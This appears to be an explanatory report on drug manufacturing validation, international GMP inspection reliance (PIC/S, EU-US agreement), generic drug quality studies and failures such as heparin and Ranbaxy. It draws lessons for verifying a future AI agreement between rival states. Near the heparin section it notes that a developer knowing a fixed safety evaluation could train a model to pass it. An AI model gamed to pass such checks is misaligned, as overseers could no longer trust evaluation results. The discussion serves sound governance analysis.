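Some validated drug batches differ a great deal from one another. The best-documented case is Advair Diskus, a widely used asthma inhaler that delivers two drugs, fluticasone and salmeterol, as a dry powder.

For *Batch-to-Batch Pharmacokinetic Variability Confounds Current Bioequivalence Regulations* (2016), Burmeister Getz, Carroll and colleagues bought three batches on the US market and gave them to 30 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer was due to inhale four doses on separate occasions, one from each of two batches and two from the third. They measured how much of each drug reached the blood.

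They applied the FDA's test for generic drugs. A generic is bioequivalent to the original if the 90% confidence intervals for the ratios of their peak blood concentrations and of their total exposures over time both lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The batch that the volunteers took twice passed easily when compared with itself, but every comparison between different batches failed.

| Comparison | Ratio of peak fluticasone concentrations | 90% confidence interval |
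|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 with itself | 99% | 87–112% |
| Batch 1 with batch 2 | 65% | 59–72% |
| Batch 1 with batch 3 | 76% | 69–85% |
| Batch 2 with batch 3 | 118% | 104–133% |

In the second row, the whole interval lies below 80%, so the difference between the batches is real and a larger trial would not have removed it.

A second trial produced much the same result. Burmeister Getz, Carroll and colleagues (2017), in *Between-Batch Pharmacokinetic Variability Inflates Type I Error Rate in Conventional Bioequivalence Trials*, gave 24 volunteers three batches of Advair and one batch of a generic candidate. All three comparisons between Advair batches failed the bioequivalence test. In the most extreme pair, one batch produced a fluticasone peak 51% higher than the other. The generic's peak ranged from 88% to 133% of Advair's, depending on the Advair batch it was compared with.

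The estimated variance between batches implies that, about half the time, two Advair batches picked at random would have true fluticasone peaks that differ by more than the 80–125% limits allow. This figure is rough because it rests on only three batches.

These differences also undermine the test for generics. The usual trial compares one batch of the generic with one batch of the original and doesn't account for variation between batches, so its confidence interval is too narrow. Burmeister Getz and colleagues calculated that the chance of wrongly passing a generic at the edge of the permitted range rises from the intended 5% to about 25%. An equivalent generic can also fail because of an unlucky choice of batch.

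This evidence has limits. The lead author worked for Oriel Therapeutics, which was developing a rival generic and had an interest in changing the test. However, *Performance of Multiple-Batch Approaches to Pharmacokinetic Bioequivalence Testing* (Burmeister Getz, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), which had co-authors from AstraZeneca, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes Advair, also describes substantial variation between batches of inhaled drugs as well established. *Equivalent Systemic Exposure to Fluticasone Propionate/Salmeterol Following Single Inhaled Doses* reports that another company's generic has since passed the standard test at all three strengths, so the variation does not make approval impossible.

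It is also unclear whether this variation between batches affects patients. The drugs act in the lungs, so their blood concentration is an imperfect guide to how well they work. Burmeister Getz and colleagues note that 15 years of widespread use had raised no general concern, but add that a subtle effect would be hard to spot in asthma, which fluctuates anyway.

Inhaler batches probably differ more in their effect on the body than batches of many other medicines, for which the 2021 paper suggests the differences may be negligible. The dose that reaches the lungs depends on fine details of the powder, and the official US standard allows a twofold range in the mass of particles small enough to breathe in. According to the medical news site MDedge, Burmeister Getz and her colleagues did not understand why Advair batches varied so widely. Batches of a second inhaler varied less. *Equivalent Lung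 Dose and Systemic Exposure of Budesonide/Formoterol Combination* reports that the fine-particle dose of budesonide ranged from 125 to 154 micrograms per inhalation across batches of the original product.

Validation shows that batches stay within the limits the regulator approved for the attributes the company measures. If those limits are wide, or if an unmeasured attribute affects how the drug works in the body, two compliant batches can still behave differently in patients.

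### Biological medicines and comparability

Living cells make biological medicines such as antibodies and vaccines. The molecules are large, and the cells attach sugar chains to many of them in slightly different patterns, so even a single batch is a mixture of closely related versions. Small changes in temperature or nutrients can alter the mixture.

Demanding identical batches would be pointless, and ICH doesn't do so. Its 2004 guideline Q5E applies when a company changes how it makes a biological medicine and has to show that the product is still comparable. The old and new versions need not be identical, but they must be highly similar, and the company must know enough about the product to conclude that any differences will not harm safety or efficacy.

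The company starts with laboratory comparisons of structure, purity and biological activity. If these are sufficient, it needs no new trials. If they reveal a difference whose effects the company can't predict, it may have to study the product in animals or patients. This avoids much clinical work, but only because earlier research has linked the laboratory measurements to effects in people.

Traces of virus and a lack of sterility are both hard to detect by testing the finished product. For these problems, and for products too complex to characterise fully, FDA asks manufacturers to pay special attention to operating limits and monitoring during production.

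### When the starting material differs each time

FDA describes two ways for a company to deal with variable ingredients. The company can reduce the variation before production, for instance by rejecting unsuitable lots, adjust the process to compensate, or do both.

Suppose each batch needs 90 grams of active substance, and the raw powder is 80% to 100% active substance, depending on the lot. A fixed recipe of 100 grams of powder would deliver between 80 and 100 grams of active substance. If the company measures each lot first, it can adjust the amount of powder to deliver 90 grams every time, using 112.5 grams of the weakest powder or 90 grams of the strongest.

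More advanced factories do this continuously, with instruments that measure the material during production and a control system that adjusts the settings in response. FDA says validation should then focus on the measurement and the control loop. In the example, a measurement that was 5% too high would make every batch about 5% too weak, even if the staff followed the procedure exactly. The method also can't correct for a property that nobody measures.

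Cell therapies made from a patient's own cells are the hardest case. In CAR-T therapy, a treatment for certain blood cancers, staff collect immune cells from the patient, add a gene that helps them recognise the cancer, grow them and return them to the same patient. Each batch treats one person. The quality of the collected cells depends on that person's illness and earlier treatment, and the company can't replace poor cells with better ones from another source.

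The company therefore keeps the procedure the same where it can, and lets some steps, such as the number of days in culture, vary within set limits depending on how the cells grow. It still tests each batch for properties such as the number of living cells and the share that carry the new gene. Because patients' cells are scarce, European rules allow a company to do some of its validation work with cells from healthy donors, although these may well grow better than cells from someone who has had several rounds of chemotherapy.

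Some batches miss their specification anyway. With an ordinary drug, the company would throw the batch away and make another. But a patient with advanced leukaemia may not live long enough for a second attempt, or may have no more usable cells to give. European rules therefore let a doctor request a batch that has failed its specification if the patient would otherwise face an immediate and serious danger and has no suitable alternative. The manufacturer has to explain the risks, and the doctor decides whether to use the batch.

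## How inspectors in different countries come to rely on one another

Most of the evidence that a drug manufacturing process works stays in the factory, in batch records, validation reports and investigations of deviations. When the factory is abroad, the importing country can send its own inspectors, or it can use the findings of inspectors who already work there, a practice regulators call reliance.

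### From a treaty to a voluntary scheme

Ten European countries made the first mutual recognition agreement for GMP inspections, which took effect in May 1971, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Inside PIC/S* (2011). Its terms are in the European Free Trade Association's *Convention for the Mutual Recognition of Inspections* (1970).

Under the Convention, an importing country's regulator could ask its counterpart in the manufacturing country about a firm's general standards, or about how the firm made and tested a particular product. The counterpart based its answer on its own inspections. If the answer was complete, the importing country had to accept those inspections as equivalent to its own. Each state also had to employ qualified inspectors and give its regulator the power to demand quality records and samples. A regulator that discovered an imminent and serious danger from a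 medicine had to warn the others immediately.

The Convention protected trade secrets in two ways. The exchange of information excluded commercial data and covered technical know-how only if it related to quality control. A manufacturer could also refuse to let its regulator pass on information. The importing country could then treat the product as one for which it had not received full information and no longer had to accept the inspection, so the manufacturer might lose its easy route into that market.

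Eight more countries joined, the last of them Australia in January 1993. According to PIC/S's own history, no more could join after that because European law no longer allowed EU countries to make such agreements with outside states on their own.

Regulators solved this in November 1995 by setting up the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a non-binding arrangement between inspectorates rather than states. Its members don't have to accept one another's reports or even exchange information, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Live from PDA/FDA Pharmaceutical Inspection Cooperation Scheme Seeks Global Harmonization*, which summarises a talk by Paul Hargreaves, then the Scheme's chair. The treaty still exists alongside the Scheme, and the name PIC/S covers both. The Scheme now has 57 members, who have committed to much less than the treaty's original ten.

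The members adopted a revised, still non-binding version of the Scheme on 2 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. PIC/S says the revision puts more emphasis on reliance, gives its training academy a bigger role, adds a membership category for organisations, and makes the rules on finance and management clearer.

### How an inspectorate joins

An applicant to PIC/S needs a law on medicines, a GMP guide equivalent to the PIC/S one, experienced inspectors, and an inspectorate with its own quality system. An applicant that is unsure whether it qualifies can first go through pre-accession, which PIC/S's *Guidelines for the Pre-Accession Procedure* (2025) describe. An official from a member inspectorate, called the rapporteur, explains the requirements and checks that the applicant has understood them, partly with an online course and a quiz. Pre-accession normally takes two years. The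 rapporteur doesn't review the applicant's plans for fixing its weaknesses, because PIC/S doesn't want the procedure to become consultancy.

The membership application is more demanding. According to PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025), the applicant fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against a checklist of 78 indicators, and provides supporting documents. In 2025 it also paid 24,000 Swiss francs. A rapporteur and colleagues from other member inspectorates then review the papers.

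Next, an audit team visits the country to see whether the inspectorate works the way its documents describe. The auditors interview staff, examine the quality system and watch the applicant's inspectors carry out at least two factory inspections. They list the corrections they expect and recommend acceptance or rejection. A sub-committee must endorse their report, and then every existing member must consent.

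The whole procedure should take no more than six years. An applicant has to start again if it goes through a major reorganisation, for example if most of its inspectors leave. If two members have assessed the applicant within the past five years under other programmes, PIC/S can review their reports instead of visiting.

Jordan is the most recent country to join PIC/S. Its Food and Drug Administration finished pre-accession and submitted a complete application in January 2021. PIC/S reviewed the application, then sent its audit team in April 2025. In November 2025 the members voted unanimously to admit Jordan, and it became the 57th member on 1 January 2026. The procedure took almost five years, including more than four before the audit visit.

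Rich countries don't necessarily join PIC/S faster. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Obtains Sought-After PIC/S Membership* reports that FDA applied in June 2005. Five PIC/S delegates from five continents made two visits, the first for two weeks, and FDA became a member in January 2011.

PIC/S regularly reassesses its members against the same checklist it uses for applicants, so that older members also have to meet current requirements.

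### Auditing the inspectors instead of the factories

The PIC/S auditors do go into factories, but only to watch the inspectors at work. What they are judging is the inspectorate.

If each of the 57 members assessed all the others itself, they would need 57 × 56 = 3,192 assessments, but sharing the results reduces this to 57. A competent local inspectorate can cover every factory in its country, including those that open later, and can return quickly when something goes wrong, whereas foreign inspectors may see a factory for a few days every few years.

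An audit of the inspectorate reveals little about any particular factory, and two observed inspections are a very small sample. By the same formula as for batches, an inspectorate that does a poor job in 30% of its inspections has a 0.7² = 49% chance of doing well in both. The real chance is probably higher, because people are likely to make a special effort for the visitors. The auditors therefore have to look for other evidence, such as whether staff follow the written procedures, much as regulators look beyond a few validation batches.

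The audit is also better at finding incompetence than dishonesty. The applicant invites the audit team and helps plan the visit. This works well for an inspectorate that wants to do its job but lacks training or good procedures. But an inspectorate under orders to protect a certain factory could try to steer the auditors to another.

### A common guide and common habits

Shared rules make another country's inspection report easier to use. PIC/S and the EU therefore revise their shared GMP guide together. The EU's new rules on keeping samples of each batch and the PIC/S version of them both took effect in September 2026. But PIC/S can only invite its members outside Europe to adopt such changes, and each has to put them into its national rules.

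Revising the guide can take years. The revision of Annex 1, the chapter on sterile medicines, began with a concept paper in February 2015. The second public consultation, in 2020, drew about 2,000 comments, according to PIC/S. The EU and PIC/S adopted the text in 2022, and it took effect on 25 August 2023, except for one paragraph that took effect a year later.

Inspectors then had to learn to apply the revised annex consistently. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the concept paper, PIC/S, EMA and the World Health Organization set up a joint group to help them. The group published its paper on how to interpret the most important changes in October 2026, three years after the annex took effect.

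Two inspectors can judge the same factory differently even when the guide is clear. PIC/S tries to make their judgements more consistent by having them work together. It normally expects each member to take part every year in a seminar, three specialist group meetings, and two or three joint visits. Inspectors who go through a factory together can learn what a foreign colleague would treat as a serious fault, which they couldn't learn from the guide.

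A regulator can also rely on other authorities' inspections of an overseas factory. Under guidance that PIC/S (2018) adopted, the regulator reviews what those authorities found and decides whether their work gives enough assurance to make its own visit unnecessary. Using this method is voluntary.

Several regulators coordinate their inspections of factories that make active pharmaceutical ingredients through an international programme. According to *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, they readily share their inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in sharing reports, and the number of joint inspections fell by 50% from one reporting period to the next.

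### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States have agreed to recognise each other's inspections. They first tried this in 1998 but never fully implemented that agreement, according to *EU & US MRA Fully Operational*, by the consultancy CAI. They began auditing each other's systems in May 2014 and signed a new agreement in 2017.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Mutual audits begin |
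| June 2017 | The European Commission confirms that FDA's inspections are equivalent to the EU's |
| 1 November 2017 | EU countries can start to rely on FDA inspections, and FDA starts to recognise EU countries |
| 11 July 2019 | FDA recognises Slovakia, the last of the 28 EU countries |
| 30 May 2023 | The agreement begins to cover veterinary medicines |
| 1 October 2025 | EU countries can start to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States |

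The EU and the US each assessed whether the other had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect to an equivalent standard, according to EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*. The EU had to assess only one agency, but FDA had to assess a separate inspectorate in every EU country, which took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. FDA finished four days before its deadline of 15 July 2019. The deadline probably helped, because the agreement could be terminated if FDA missed it, although an extension was possible, according to RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*.

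FDA and most EU inspectorates already belonged to PIC/S by then, so they had passed its audits and worked from very similar guides. FDA still assessed each country for itself, because PIC/S membership was not enough when the result was going to be binding.

The agreement also means that companies no longer have to retest medicines on arrival in the EU if the medicines were made and tested in the United States, according to *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019), from Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator. An authorised expert in the EU still has to certify each batch.

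Some products remain outside the agreement. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) shows that the EU and US were still working in 2025 to add vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. FDA recognised 16 EU countries for veterinary medicines in 2023, but full coverage came only in May 2026, according to *EMA publishes updated Q&A on EU-US MRA*.

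Each side also keeps the right to inspect factories in the other's territory (EMA, 2026). For factories elsewhere, reliance is optional. EU authorities decide case by case whether an FDA inspection in, say, India lets them postpone their own (EMA, 2025).

The EU and the US keep checking after they recognise each other's inspections. EU inspectorates audit one another, and they carried out nine of these audits on site in 2025. An FDA representative attended every meeting of EMA's inspectors' group that year.

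### How many inspections reliance has saved

Public figures on the savings are scarce. Redica Systems, a company that sells data on inspections, reported in 2020 that FDA had received over 200 inspection reports from European authorities that year and had deferred nearly as many inspections of its own. The pandemic kept most inspectors at home that year, so FDA would have had to defer many of those inspections anyway.

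EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026), from the European federation of research-based drug companies, found that drug companies received 25% fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2015–2019. Foreign inspections between PIC/S members were at their lowest level since 2015. For the first time in the survey's 23 years, no new country began inspecting abroad.

EFPIA, whose members want fewer inspections, concludes that reliance is starting to work. The timing fits, but the survey doesn't establish that reliance caused the drop in visits, since tighter budgets would also reduce them. Most of the factories that received foreign inspectors were in the EU, the United States and Singapore, which have strong regulators, so the figures are less informative about factories in countries that worry importing regulators more.

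The survey also shows why duplicate inspections continue. One company received inspectors from Singapore, a PIC/S member, and from an EU country in the same year, and both inspections covered the same areas. Some agencies' internal rules require their own staff to visit at least every five years. Others hesitate to rely on a foreign report because it describes its scope in slightly different words. EFPIA wants each site to have a single inspection, by the domestic authority, that all other regulators rely on. Regulators are still far from that, even among countries on good terms.

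### Cooperation between rivals

Countries that distrust each other take part in the same bodies. Iran's drug regulator joined PIC/S in January 2018, along with those of Turkey and Mexico (PIC/S, 2017). The United States had been a member for seven years. Today every member has to consent to a new admission, and if the same rule applied in 2017, FDA must have agreed to admit Iran. It would have given up little by agreeing, because membership didn't oblige it to accept Iranian inspections.

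Russia has been less successful. It applied for pre-accession in August 2017, but by 2022 PIC/S had frozen its application, as Citeline's *PIC/S Resumes Assessment Of Countries Seeking To Join Inspection Scheme* reported. In April 2022 PIC/S revised its accession guidelines to allow such a freeze on grounds that include armed conflict. The timing suggests the invasion of Ukraine was the reason. Technical cooperation of this kind can therefore stop when political relations break down.

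China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), joined ICH in 2017 and its management committee in 2018, so Chinese officials now help write and adopt the guidelines that American and European companies follow.

China's accession to PIC/S has taken longer. PIC/S received a pre-accession request from China's regulator, the NMPA, in September 2021 (PIC/S, 2021). The pre-accession stage took nearly two years, according to DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights*. In the same article, the rapporteur, Jacques Morénas of the French regulator, pointed out that China has many levels of authority, from national to provincial. The auditors will have to assess inspectorates across these levels as well as the agency in Beijing.

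NMPA then applied for full membership, and PIC/S gave it applicant status in November 2023, again with Morénas as rapporteur (PIC/S, 2023). PIC/S had announced no decision by November 2026, so China's application still appears to be pending. Under the six-year limit, the members should decide by late 2029.

Foreign regulators often have to travel to China to check a factory there, and Chinese law has made some of them nervous. Inspectors collect documents and data as part of their job, and in July 2023 China extended its anti-espionage law to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", without defining the phrase. In 2024 some German inspectors reportedly refused to travel to China for fear of arrest. A 2021 Chinese data security law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official permission, and a company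 may not know whether a foreign drug regulator counts as one.

These laws have not kept foreign inspectors out of China. FDA made more unannounced inspections in China and India in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. The United States and China share guidelines through ICH, but FDA still sends its own inspectors to Chinese factories.

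### When a state expects another to cheat

An AI agreement between rivals would probably have to start from this relationship between the United States and China, rather than the one between the United States and the EU. Experience with medicine inspections suggests that rivals can agree on a written standard and train inspectors together, as long as no country has to accept another's conclusions. It also shows that a country will sometimes let a rival's inspectors into commercially sensitive factories.

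China has a strong reason to allow foreign inspections. An importing country that can't inspect a factory can refuse to buy from it, and the exporter loses the market. The 1970 Convention worked the same way when a manufacturer withheld information. This pressure would be much weaker for AI. A government that wanted a powerful model for its own military or intelligence services would have no need to sell it abroad, so other countries couldn't apply pressure by refusing to buy it.

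The record contains no real test of whether audits can expose a government that helps its companies cheat. PIC/S assumes that an inspectorate wants to find violations, which is usually reasonable for medicines, because the country's own citizens take many of the same drugs. If a government gave its inspectors false records to show to visitors, PIC/S auditors might well not notice. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, since PIC/S didn't design its audits to look for such deception.

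The pharmaceutical record also offers no quick way to build trust. The EU and the United States are allies, and their inspectors already knew each other's methods, but FDA still needed five years. Rivals who wanted an AI agreement sooner would have to start by giving each other's inspectors direct access, or by using technical checks that don't depend on trusting the other side's officials.

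## What outcome studies and quality failures show about harmonised rules

Regulators share manufacturing rules and inspection findings on the assumption that this makes medicines safer, but nobody has tested this directly by comparing a world with harmonised rules to one without them. The available evidence is limited to comparisons of drugs made in different countries for the same market, inspection records, and investigations of a few disasters.

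### Generic drugs made in India and the United States

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025), the largest outcome study, compared reports of serious harm from generic drugs made in emerging economies with reports for those made in advanced economies. All the drugs were sold in the United States, so FDA's manufacturing rules applied to all of them.

The researchers first had to find out which factory made each drug. FDA treats this information as confidential and won't release it even under a freedom of information request, but drug companies file their labels in a public database called Structured Product Labeling. Ball (2025), a co-author, told a US Senate committee in *Prescription for Trouble* that the team extracted factory identifiers from these labels, then used FDA's approval numbers to connect each drug to the agency's database of adverse events.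 An event counts as serious if, for example, the patient dies, goes to hospital or becomes disabled.

The study compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, the same dosage form (such as a tablet) and the same route into the body. The FDA regards such drugs as equivalent in design, so Ball argues that manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation for any difference in harm. The sample contained 1,284 drugs from emerging economies and 1,159 from advanced ones, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. India made 93% of the first group. The United States made 81% of the second, according to Thomas's *Study finds significantly higher adverse events in generic drugs imported from India* (2025). The data cover drugs sold between 2009 and 2018, according to Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs to Safety Risk* (2025).

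The Indian drugs had 54% more serious adverse events than their American equivalents. According to a news release from the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, this figure is adjusted for sales volume and other factors. Drugs that had been on the market for several years accounted for the whole difference. Noh and colleagues suspect cost-cutting, because prices fall as more companies start making an old drug, and buyers can't see which of them have economised on quality.

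### Whether reporting bias could explain the gap

The adverse event database contains only reported cases, so a difference in reporting rates can produce a 54% gap between two equally good versions of a drug. If each version harms 1,000 patients, and 10% of cases are reported for the American version and 15.4% for the Indian one, the database will contain 100 reports for the American version and 154 for the Indian one.

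Ball answers that such errors should be random with respect to where a drug was made, and so would not produce so strong a result. He has a point, since most patients and doctors don't know where a generic came from and so can't report Indian drugs selectively. But drug companies also collect complaints and pass them on to FDA, and some are probably more thorough than others. The cheapest version of a drug will also look worse if the hospitals and insurers that buy it tend to serve sicker people. Any such bias would have to affect mainly older drugs to fit the findings. This makes a pure reporting effect less likely, but differences between patients could still follow that pattern.

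The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large Indian companies, rejected the study. According to Deccan Herald, it objected that the database has reporting bias, lacks figures on how many people took each drug, and cannot establish causation. The study's adjustment for sales volume partly makes up for the missing figures. The objection about causation is correct, and it also applies to the researchers' theory about costs, since they had no data on what happened inside the factories. The researchers asked FDA to investigate the causes using its more detailed records, ScienceAlert reported.

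The Alliance also pointed to inspection results. The worst of FDA's three inspection classifications, "official action indicated", means that it found problems serious enough to justify regulatory action. The share of inspections of Indian companies that received this classification fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024, compared with 14% worldwide. These figures are less reassuring because Indian factories usually knew in advance when inspectors were coming.

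The FDA has not accepted that Indian generics are worse. Its *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) repeats that generics must meet the same quality standards wherever a company makes them, and warns that anecdotes can leave out important context.

Testing the medicines themselves would avoid the reporting problem. *Poisoned Pills* (Clark-Joseph, 2026) describes a project with the US military that has tested 25 drugs from 359 suppliers. The project rated 72% of the suppliers green and 15% red, and for certain drugs it found more contaminants, on average, in Indian and Chinese products than in American ones. Price did not predict quality, which slightly weakens the case that cost-cutting is to blame. Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure, the company that runs the tests, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they are necessary.

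None of this measures the effect of PIC/S membership. India does not belong to PIC/S and has no agreement with the United States to recognise inspections, so Noh and colleagues compared one regulator's rules at home and in a distant country where that regulator had less information. If their result is right, a common written standard did not produce equal quality when enforcement differed.

Researchers could study PIC/S more directly, because countries joined in different years. They could compare FDA's findings at a country's factories before and after it joined, using countries that had not yet joined as a control. But countries have to improve their inspectorates before they join, so it would be hard to separate the effect of membership from the effect of those reforms.

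### The fall in inspections after 2020

The pandemic created a natural experiment in reduced inspection. Cuddy, Lu and Ridley (2023), in *FDA Global Drug Inspections*, found that FDA made 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones in 2022 than in 2019. Drug production, drug imports, and FDA's overall budget and staffing did not fall by similar amounts.

*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the 2022 drop in foreign inspections at 72%. Its annual counts are by fiscal year, which starts in October.

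| FDA drug inspections | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Factories subject to inspection, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 155 | 9 | 83 | 212 | 592 |
| China | 167 | 30 | 25 | 17 | 90 | 487 |
| All foreign countries | 977 | 374 | 59 | 276 | 621 | 2,763 |
| United States | 694 | 376 | 306 | 487 | 444 | 1,980 |

At the 2023 rate, FDA would visit an Indian factory about once every three years on average, and a Chinese one about once every five. Inspections continued to recover in fiscal year 2024, when FDA made 972 routine quality inspections, 27% more than the year before, according to The Medicine Maker's *Tightened Surveillance*. That was still below the 2019 figure, which FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* puts at over 1,300.

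The inspections that did go ahead produced worse results. GAO found that the share ending in the worst class rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021. FDA was concentrating on the factories that worried it most, so the rise doesn't show that standards had slipped. The factories it visited during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a record of problems as those it skipped, according to Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*. FDA also made so few visits that the number of worst-class results fell from roughly 220 to 110. It was probably missing more bad factories than before, even though the share of visits that found one had more than doubled.

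Cuddy and colleagues also found that factories that had gone longer without an inspection tended to have poorer compliance. FDA normally inspects risky factories sooner, so factories with long gaps would be expected to comply better, if anything. This makes it more plausible that inspections keep standards up. But the study measures compliance, not harm to patients, and doesn't show whether the missing inspections led to worse medicines.

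### What inspectors find when nobody expects them

American factories usually get no warning of an inspection, whereas foreign ones have traditionally had weeks or months, mostly for practical reasons. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists visas, travel arrangements, access to the site, and the need to have the right staff and records available.

Some companies have used advance notice of an inspection to obstruct it. RAPS's *A Peek Behind the Curtain* describes security camera footage from Hetero, an Indian manufacturer, that shows people shredding documents in the middle of the night, hours before the FDA was due. *FDA Warns Indian Firm for Impeding Inspection* (Mezher, 2017) reports that another Indian company, Vikshara, avoided an announced visit by pretending that its workers were on strike.

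Congress told FDA to try unannounced inspections, and a pilot began in India in March 2022. According to GAO, an "unannounced" inspection can come with up to 72 hours' notice, while an announced one comes with at least eight weeks' notice. By May 2024, inspectors had begun 94 unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China. FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind across the two countries and expects the final evaluation to take several more years.

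Outside researchers have already analysed data from the Indian pilot. In a working paper that Ball summarises in his testimony, he and three of his co-authors from the generics study compared inspections made with long notice before the pilot with later inspections of the same factories made without it. The odds of the worst result rose by nearly 250%, to almost 3.5 times their earlier level. If 10% of the announced inspections had ended in the worst result (odds of 1 to 9), about 28% of the surprise inspections would have (odds of about 3.5 to 9).

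Comparing each factory with itself removes any fixed difference between good and bad factories, so it gives better evidence about inspection methods than comparing Indian and American factories would. But the surprise visits differed from earlier inspections in more than the lack of notice. GAO reports that FDA sent two investigators on each surprise visit, for safety, while most earlier inspections had only one, and two people may well find more problems than one. The surprise visits also came later, after a long gap in inspections. FDA's own evaluation should help account for the timing, since the pilot also includes announced inspections.

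The team also found more serious adverse events for Indian factories with announced inspections than for similar American factories with unannounced ones. This adds little, because notice and country overlapped completely in the comparison, so the effect of notice can't be separated from other differences between the two countries.

On 6 May 2025, one day after an executive order from President Trump, FDA announced that it would expand surprise inspections abroad without waiting for its own evaluation, according to Eglovitch and Mezher (2025), in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*. FDA argued that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had time to prepare. That comparison covers food and medical devices as well as drugs. For drug inspections alone in 2019, Eglovitch reports that a larger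 share ended in the worst class at home (14%) than abroad (9%).

EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* (2026) announces another study that seems to support FDA, but most of the study's inspection results probably have nothing to do with drug factories. The study, co-written by someone who runs a regulatory data company, found objectionable conditions in 61.9% of foreign inspections and 49.3% of American ones. It analysed more than 177,000 results from about a decade, but FDA made fewer than 1,700 drug inspections in 2019.

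Newer figures count inspections, not what inspectors found. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by Miller and Zeta, gives the share of inspections by FDA's offices in India and China that were unannounced.

| FDA office | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026, part of the year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139, or about 65 | 87% of 76, or about 66 |
| China | 19% of 192, or about 36 | 61% of 114, or about 70 |

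In China, the number of surprise inspections had nearly doubled before the year ended. In India, the share of inspections that were unannounced rose sharply, mainly because there were fewer announced ones.

Surprise inspections are also hard to arrange abroad. Some Indian factories are in special economic zones that inspectors can't enter without an escort, so they have to wait at the gate while somebody calls the company, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. Investigators based in the country avoid some travel problems, but GAO found that seven of FDA's nine posts for them in China were vacant in June 2024, as were four of seven in India. The need for a visa would matter more in an AI agreement. A drug inspector is usually trying to surprise a company, which the host government has no particular reason to warn, but a government hiding its own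 violation would learn from the visa application that inspectors were coming.

### Heparin and a test that could be fooled

An investigation of a disaster can show exactly how a safeguard failed, but not how often safeguards fail or how many disasters the rules prevented. The cases below are useful mainly because each involves a different weakness.

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients who received it had severe reactions, including sudden drops in blood pressure. Chemists found oversulfated chondroitin sulfate in the active ingredient from a supplier in Changzhou, China. This substance does not occur in nature, so somebody must have made it. It cost far less than heparin, which had become scarce after an outbreak of pig disease.

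Estimates of the US death toll vary widely. Fuqua School of Business's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* gives 81, while a medical journal commentary by Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann, which Clark-Joseph attached to his testimony, gives 238. Many heparin patients are already very ill, so the total depends on how closely a death must match the typical reaction to be counted.

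The official test for heparin measured how well a sample slowed the clotting of blood plasma. The adulterant also slowed clotting, so the adulterated heparin passed. Whoever added it almost certainly chose it for that reason, although nobody has publicly established who did. The US Pharmacopeia then added tests of molecular structure, which easily detect this adulterant.

FDA had never inspected the Changzhou factory because it had mistaken the factory for one with a similar name. An inspection might have found poor control of suppliers. But the adulterant probably entered further up the supply chain, in workshops that FDA had little chance of seeing, and every document at the factory could have been accurate.

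Publishing a quality test helps honest manufacturers meet the standard, but it also helps dishonest ones make substandard products that pass. A fixed safety evaluation for AI would have the same weakness, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer those and little else.

The FDA became stricter with foreign manufacturers after 2008, and shortages of more than 200 medicines followed, according to Schulman and Kellermann. They write that the agency then put avoiding shortages ahead of safety, and in some cases let companies ship scarce drugs from factories it had banned. A factory run by Intas, an Indian company, shows why a regulator might make such exceptions. Employees had poured acid over quality records to keep inspectors from reading them, but the factory was one of only two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin to the United States. After it failed an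 inspection in 2023, there was a shortage of the drug for months.

Strict inspections may reduce drug shortages in the longer run. Gies College of Business (2025) describes research that linked bad inspection results to fewer later shortages, apparently because factories fixed their problems. This doesn't help a patient who needs cisplatin this month, so the regulator has to consider both immediate and long-term supply.

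### Ranbaxy and records that were false

Ranbaxy was one of India's largest drug companies and a major supplier of generics to the United States. Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, discovered that the company had been inventing data and reported this to the FDA in 2005. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

Some of the false records concerned stability tests. A manufacturer stores samples under set conditions and tests them at intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to see whether the drug breaks down. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other but reported that they were months apart. It also kept samples in a refrigerator, where drugs usually last longer than under the required conditions.

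Inspectors rely heavily on documents because they are on site for only a few days and can't watch a test that takes nine months. Falsified results look better than real ones, so an inspector who relies on the paperwork will tend to trust a dishonest factory more than an honest one that has recorded a few deviations.

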